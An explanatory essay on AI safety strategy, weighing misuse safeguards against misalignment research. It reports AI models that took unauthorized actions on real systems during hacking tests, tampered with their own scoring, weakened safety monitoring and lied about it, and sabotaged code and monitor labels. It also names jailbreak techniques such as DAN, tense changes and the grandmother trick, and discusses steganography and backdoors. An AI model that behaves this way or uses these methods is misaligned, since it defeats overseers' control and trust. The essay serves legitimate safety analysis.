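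But this pressure didn't necessarily make a catastrophe less likely. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the jailbreak. If its tests are right, though, the government forced it to block something that gave attackers almost no additional help, and this hurt ordinary programmers. After the model returned, Anthropic proposed a severity scale on which a jailbreak starts at the lowest rating if it takes attackers no further than their existing tools, however many tasks it works on.

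Some of Fable 5's safeguards also protected Anthropic's business. The launch classifiers covered distillation, which means training a competing model on another model's answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) also describes a restriction on helping develop frontier language models, which the company said was meant to avoid speeding up developers with weaker safeguards. At first, this restriction made the model less effective without notifying the user. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* criticized the restriction for entrenching Anthropic's market position. Within days, Anthropic replaced it with a switch to an older model.

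Blocking distillation may still reduce misuse. Orr believes that companies that publish their weights keep up largely by distilling the best models. If so, a filter that blocks distillation could delay the models that API safeguards can't control. But the filter would also protect Anthropic's revenue, so the company has a strong reason to build it whether or not safety researchers join the team.

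The claim that companies would do the work anyway is much less convincing for the industry as a whole. The leading companies face many of the same commercial pressures, yet FAR.AI found large differences in how well their models resist jailbreaks. Stein-Perlman noted in 2025 that xAI's model did not refuse direct requests about making sarin, though he acknowledged this might be intentional. Commercial pressure can also work against safeguards. A commenter under Greenblatt's post imagined a biology student who, after a mistaken ban, switches to a less strict competitor, perhaps paying more.

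Strict filters can also make a product look worse. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% in independent testing affected by its safeguards. Anthropic accepted drawbacks of this kind, but a company less concerned about safety might not. One more safety researcher could therefore make more difference at xAI than at Anthropic.

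### Who gives up what

How much misuse work takes away from alignment research depends on who does it. Axios' *Help wanted* counted 32 openings at Anthropic for people to prevent misuse, including analysts who specialize in explosives, nuclear weapons and financial scams. A nuclear weapons expert who takes one of these jobs probably wouldn't have worked on alignment otherwise. The company said it employed hundreds of people dedicated to safety, but that figure doesn't separate misuse work from misalignment work.

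The same is true of much of the existing team. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a team with specialists in policy, enforcement, product and data science. The commenter's objection applies better to the machine-learning researchers Orr wanted, but his post didn't require safety experience, so some of them might otherwise have worked on ordinary AI products.

Anthropic has also moved people into protective work from outside safety. In a company-wide effort that began in April 2026, it redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers moved from training new models to safeguards and security. These transfers took effort from products and more capable models, so they don't show what Anthropic gives up when it hires an experienced alignment researcher to improve a classifier, which is what worries Greenblatt and Stein-Perlman.

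### How far misalignment is from solved

Anthropic's formal assessments of misalignment have been fairly reassuring. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would take misaligned actions that contributed substantially to a catastrophe. They also noted that Anthropic's scaling policy had so far come into force mainly because of misuse. The company again rated the risk from misalignment as very low when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

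On July 30 Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents during hacking tests. The testers had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and a configuration mistake had left a test environment connected to the internet. On August 4 AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during another test, which deliberately gave it internet access.

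Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes its models' attacks on real systems to poor operational security and two alignment failures. The models appeared to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The testing conditions made this more likely, because the models in the July incidents had been told they had no internet access. Anthropic had not yet established how far the models recognized that they were attacking real systems.

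The company suspected that cheating during training was partly responsible. To test this, it trained a model on 80 tasks that earlier models had cheated on or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organizations' systems and tampered with the process that scored it. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree.

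Developers can work on this cause, but Anthropic has found it hard to remove. In April 2026 it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. Even so, some flawed tasks stayed in use too long because human reviewers dismissed automated warnings as false alarms.

OpenAI has had similar trouble. It disclosed that models had used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed test environment. By mid-October it had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, according to Fortune. ABC News later reported two cases in which OpenAI's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied it.

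METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published a review in October 2026 of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If so, this protection will weaken as models improve. The review is good evidence for Greenblatt and Stein-Perlman's view that misalignment is far from solved, though it doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is or how much one more researcher could do about it.

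The essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that the misaligned personas developers have seen so far are the easy version of the problem. A critic replied that alignment is easier than expected because developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, as engineers do when a bridge falls. The critic thought that current investment seemed to be working, and that Anthropic's alignment researchers should keep going while other people did something else. The incidents of 2026 partly fit this view, since Anthropic changed its practices in response. But developers can learn only from failures they notice, and METR was not confident that the methods in Anthropic's report would detect a higher risk.

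## Whether misuse and misalignment are separate problems

The argument over where to put safety researchers assumes that misuse and misalignment are different problems. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, proposed dropping the distinction in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a short talk that drew on research he had done at OpenAI. He offered the proposal as a provocation. The other speakers disagreed about a lot, but they all treated misuse and misalignment as separate risks.

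Ngo's reason was that AI systems are changing from tools into agents. A person who wants to misuse an agent will give it a goal and let it work alone. Its behavior may then look just like that of an agent that arrived at the goal without human help. When GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's test network, for example, the testers supplied the goal and the model did everything else. A security team watching the network probably couldn't have told from the attack alone whether a person had asked for it.

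### Ngo's technical comparisons

Companies monitor users for misuse and AI systems for misalignment, and Ngo thinks much of the infrastructure would be the same. Anthropic seems to agree, since it set up its Safeguards Research Team to develop monitoring for both. Software that collects transcripts, scores them and sends the worst to a person can serve either purpose, but the monitors have to recognize different things. A recipe for a nerve agent is dangerous whoever reads it, and developers can write thousands of examples in advance, but sabotaged code can look like ordinary code with a mistake in it.

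Ngo also compared hidden changes of aim with backdoors, which are flaws that someone plants in a model so that a particular input changes its behavior. A misaligned model might similarly behave well until some situation leads it to pursue a different aim. In both cases the developer has to find the inputs that would cause a radical change. The comparison is useful for research because scientists can plant backdoors and check whether their methods find them. But a planted trigger can be a fixed phrase, whereas a misaligned model might change course when many small clues suggest that nobody is watching. Backdoors are also very different from the daily work of a team that filters questions about viruses, so even a close resemblance between backdoors and misalignment would be weak evidence that the team's work helps with misalignment.

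Jailbreaks may have a closer counterpart in misalignment, because one AI system can exploit another. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, a 2024 report from FAR.AI, explains how this can happen during training. Developers often have one model grade another's answers, and the model in training can learn to get high marks by exploiting the grader's mistakes instead of doing what the developers wanted. A grader that is harder to fool would reduce this problem, so robustness research could directly reduce misalignment risk.

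The FAR.AI researchers also tested whether robustness to one attack carries over to another. They trained models to withstand random strings of text at the end of film reviews and emails, then attacked them with a much stronger method that searches for the most damaging string. The larger models became harder to fool, but the smaller ones did not. This is modest evidence that a defense against people would also work against a capable AI system, because even the largest model had only about a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and human researchers designed both attacks.

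Ngo's example was steganography, in which AI systems pass each other hidden messages. He saw this as the same technical problem as jailbreaking, with an AI system in place of the human attacker. But a jailbreak works on a model that would otherwise refuse, while AI systems that exchange hidden messages may be cooperating. If they are, training the receiver to refuse wouldn't help much.

A filter that reads the messages might help if it can decode them. People attacking Anthropic's earlier classifiers got the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings". *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a newer design that makes such codes easier to catch because its classifier also sees the question that set up the code. But two cooperating models might use a code that isn't explained in any transcript.

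### The misaligned coalition

Ngo argued that for governance, the kind of actor matters more than whether a person or an AI system is in charge. He thinks the worst bioweapons probably come from governments, though people often focus on terrorists using openly published models. Governments will have powerful AI whether or not companies publish their weights, so someone who worries mainly about governments might want more open models to help defenders. Misalignment varies in the same way, since a misaligned system on one server in the Bahamas is a very different problem from one that runs throughout a major military.

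Ngo proposed the term "misaligned coalition" for a group of humans and AI systems that tries to seize power illegitimately. Terrorist groups and law-breaking companies could qualify. He said that people who want to stop such a group usually don't need to know whether its humans or its AI systems are leading it.

This definition works better for defenders than for developers. A security team can shut out an intruder without knowing who sent it, but a developer that wants to prevent the next attack needs to know whether to ban a customer or retrain a model. The definition also leaves out a lone attacker who wants to kill people and has no interest in power. Anthropic designed its strictest filters partly to stop such people.

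### Two meanings of misuse

In a late 2024 note on *Buck's Shortform*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argued that misuse is already too broad a category because it covers two fundamentally different dangers. The first is that AI could give weak actors the power to do enormous harm in areas where it doesn't help defenders as much. For example, terrorists might use it to make biological weapons that are now beyond them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried seriously to make such weapons and failed. The second danger is that AI could give people who are already powerful far more control over everyone else. A head of government might stage a coup and stay in power through constant surveillance, or the chief executive of an AI company might become a dictator.

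Safeguards aimed at users address only the danger from weak actors. Refusals, filters and the removal of dangerous knowledge from training data can stop a customer, but they do little to stop a chief executive who can order staff to turn them off, or a government that takes over the model. For those cases, Shlegeris suggested transparency, so that a small group can't easily seize power in secret, and better security against thieves and insiders. But a commenter pointed out that the most dangerous people may not need to steal a model, because they will be "fully authorized to misuse" it.

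Shlegeris also argued that many discussions of misuse blur the difference between misuse by terrorists and misuse by powerful people. In his view, people defend the reasonable claim that companies must stop terrorists from getting help, then speak as if this work addressed the major risks of misuse. This implies that the companies aren't creating huge risks themselves. He thought it could lead to too much investment in filters and too little in preventing powerful people from abusing AI.

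He didn't name a company that does this. Anthropic avoids the mistake by describing its ASL-3 safeguards as limited to CBRN weapons. But a company could still give the wrong impression by publishing a lot about weapons filters and little about which of its own staff can use an unrestricted model.

Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher, replied that robust refusals might also hinder an insider. Suppose a chief executive asks the company's ordinary model to help with a coup. If it refuses and resists jailbreaks, the chief executive needs a version without refusal training, and the company can control who uses that version. If the ordinary model is easy to jailbreak, the company would have to restrict it too, which would slow down legitimate work.

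Roger conceded that robustness would be nearly useless against more ordinary abuses, such as increased surveillance of dissidents. His argument also depends on access rules that the chief executive can't override. Robust refusals could make such rules more practical but can't replace them.

Ngo and Shlegeris disagree less than they first appear to. Ngo also distinguishes small actors, who become more dangerous as AI spreads, from large actors, who become more dangerous as control of AI becomes more concentrated. Filters on customers mainly address the small actors, whichever scheme is better.

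### How much of the work transfers

Someone who thinks misuse is a fairly small risk might still join a safeguards team if the work also made misaligned AI less dangerous. A commenter on *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic* saw this benefit as the main reason to take the job but had no strong view about how large it would be. They thought one could reasonably argue that it would be comparable to the benefit of somewhat thoughtful work on Anthropic's alignment science team. The argument would be stronger for someone who deliberately built safeguards that also apply to misalignment.

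For its 2022 alignment paper *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Redwood Research trained a classifier to reject story continuations in which someone gets hurt. The researchers wanted to study settings where a single failure could be catastrophic, though the task resembled content moderation. Contractors searched for violent passages that the classifier would miss, and the researchers trained it on what they found. The original goal was a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never allowed a continuation in which someone was hurt.

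The project fell well short of its goal. Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, from September 2022, reports that the system still failed on randomly sampled passages. One researcher took about 40 minutes to produce a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of describing an injury. The team suspected that much of the apparent improvement came from the classifier learning to recognize signs of the contractors' methods.

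Part of the problem was the choice of task, because the classifier could fail by not understanding that a passage described an injury. A larger model would make fewer such mistakes, but this wouldn't teach researchers much about alignment. The catastrophes that most worried the team, such as an AI system hacking its own data center and feeding the operators fake data, require so much skill that a system able to cause them would also be able to avoid them.

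Training a weapons filter's classifier on more chemistry probably won't help with misalignment, but a better way to find a model's worst failures might.

The probes in Anthropic's 2026 classifiers are a more successful case of shared methods. They come from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. As a model processes each token, or small piece of text, it produces a large set of numbers known as activations. Cunningham and colleagues trained probes to turn these numbers into a probability that the exchange is harmful. In its simplest form, a probe calculates

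p = σ(Wᵀψₜ + b),

where ψₜ stands for the activations at token t. Training sets the weights W and the constant b, and the function σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. During training, the researchers averaged the scores over neighboring tokens so that one odd token wouldn't mark a whole exchange as harmful. The model has to produce the activations anyway, so the probe costs very little. It also seems to detect signs of harm that separate classifiers miss, and the two work better together.

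Here interpretability helped with misuse, but the argument for joining a safeguards team needs misuse work to help with misalignment. It might, since a company that already runs probes on all its traffic could add one for deception. But Cunningham and colleagues had labeled examples of harmful exchanges to train on, and a comparable collection of real deception by capable models would be much harder to assemble.

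Removing dangerous knowledge looks more promising. A July 2026 entry on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a way to confine knowledge that has both good and dangerous uses to particular modules of a model, which the developer can switch off. If this works well, a model with its virology module off can't help a terrorist make a virus, and it can't use that knowledge for its own aims either. Another entry from that month describes models from several developers sabotaging code and falsifying labels for AI monitoring. The method would do much less about this behavior, because it requires only ordinary skills.

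Account checks should transfer least from misuse to misalignment. Orr's team uses signals from a customer's account to help identify misuse, and Anthropic can ban the customer. But a misaligned model may have no outside user; it could be working for the company's own engineers, whose accounts would pass every check. When Claude models broke into real systems during the hacking tests that Anthropic reported in July 2026, there was no malicious customer to ban. A filter on hacking might have stopped some of the attacks, because it can block an action no matter who or what initiates it, but the testers had turned the cyber safeguards off.

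A misaligned model might also know much more about the defenses than a customer does. In his research on containing untrusted models, Shlegeris often assumes that the model knows exactly which safety measures it faces, though he doubts that his full set of assumptions would hold in most dangerous cases.

### Whether jailbreaks are evidence of misalignment

*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, a post from early 2026, treats jailbreaks as alignment failures themselves. Companies train models to refuse requests for things like nerve-agent recipes, and nobody deliberately rewards a model for supplying them. Models are also trained on enough text to recognize that such help is wrong. Yet people have got past refusals by translating a request into Zulu, putting it in the past tense or placing it inside a data file.

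On this account, the model learned narrow habits that produced the right answers in training, but not the rule against helping people cause serious harm. This is inner misalignment, in which training rewards the right behavior but the model learns something else. The post uses jailbreaks to challenge the view that capable models will absorb human values almost automatically from the many examples in their training data. A rule against obvious, serious harm should be among the easiest to learn, and companies have strong commercial reasons to teach it.

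One commenter objected that a language model can play many characters, and only a character can be aligned or misaligned. For example, a well-known jailbreak tells the model to be DAN, who can "Do Anything Now". On this view, the usual assistant keeps its values but is no longer the character answering. Jeremy Andreoletti, who defended the post, accepted much of this but replied that what matters is whether the whole system is safe. He argued that if alignment were easy, companies should be able to keep the helpful assistant in charge even when a user tries to replace it.

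The same commenter argued that other jailbreaks work by deceit. In one old trick, a user claims that their dead grandmother used to sing them to sleep with a recipe for napalm. A model that recites the recipe to comfort a grieving grandchild is gullible, but its moral judgment may be sound. The trick gives the model a moral reason to help, so its success might even be evidence that the model has absorbed some human morality. Another commenter replied that many jailbreaks, including some that are close to gibberish, don't give the model a false belief.

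Others thought the post asked too much, since con artists manipulate people too. A password is also, in a sense, an input that defeats a computer's defenses, but it is safe because attackers can't easily find it. The commenter who raised the point about characters cited a paper as proof that the right prompt can make almost any possible behavior nearly certain, but withdrew that claim after rereading the paper.

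The tricks that involve no deception are the post's best evidence. A person who understood why they shouldn't give out a sarin recipe wouldn't change their mind because the request used a different verb tense. These failures suggest that refusal training has often generalized badly, which weakens the case that alignment comes easily. They are much weaker evidence that models have harmful aims of their own, because a jailbroken model is usually doing what its user wants.

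Stopping jailbreaks also doesn't necessarily improve a model's values. FAR.AI searched for a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 and found none. But Anthropic protects that model with separate classifiers, which can keep a dangerous answer from the user even if the model would write one.

### How better alignment can make misuse worse

*Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) treats jailbreaks as a form of alignment that happens while someone is using the model. The term fits in that a successful attacker has made the model do what a person wants.

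Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see a wider problem with obedient AI, which is that alignment can make catastrophic misuse easier. They focus on future systems that can do every kind of intellectual work much better than people. Someone would find it extremely hard to use such a system to cause a catastrophe without being able to control it, and alignment provides that control. Training that makes a model more helpful and honest also makes its advice on weapons more useful. Refusal training counteracts this, but jailbreaks and further training can defeat it. A company's own developers can also use alignment methods to give a model harmful goals, and filters on customers wouldn't prevent that.

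The trade-off between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse isn't inevitable, because it depends partly on whose interests the model serves. A model aligned with one group may disregard everyone else, which wouldn't happen if it were aligned with everyone whose interests matter morally. Alignment also comes in degrees. Developers might align a model enough to prevent an AI takeover without making it reliable enough to use as a weapon. Both risks might also remain, if the model is obedient enough to help with one catastrophic attack but still liable to seize power.

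A model with fixed goals is harder to repurpose for harm, but its developers may be unable to fix a mistake in those goals. Many safety researchers therefore want models to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct them from outside. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that people could also repurpose a corrigible model, including to cause a catastrophe.

They think robustness is probably an exception to the trade-off. It makes a model's behavior more stable under attack without making the model more obedient, so they see no equally direct way for it to contribute to a misuse catastrophe. Robustness could still do harm indirectly, because a perfectly robust model with badly chosen goals would be hard to redirect. They also favor measures such as outside risk assessments and identity checks on customers, which could reduce one danger without increasing the other.

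Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung acknowledge that their argument is speculative. If they are right, though, success in alignment would make misuse safeguards more valuable, because a malicious user who got past the safeguards would get much more reliable help from the model.
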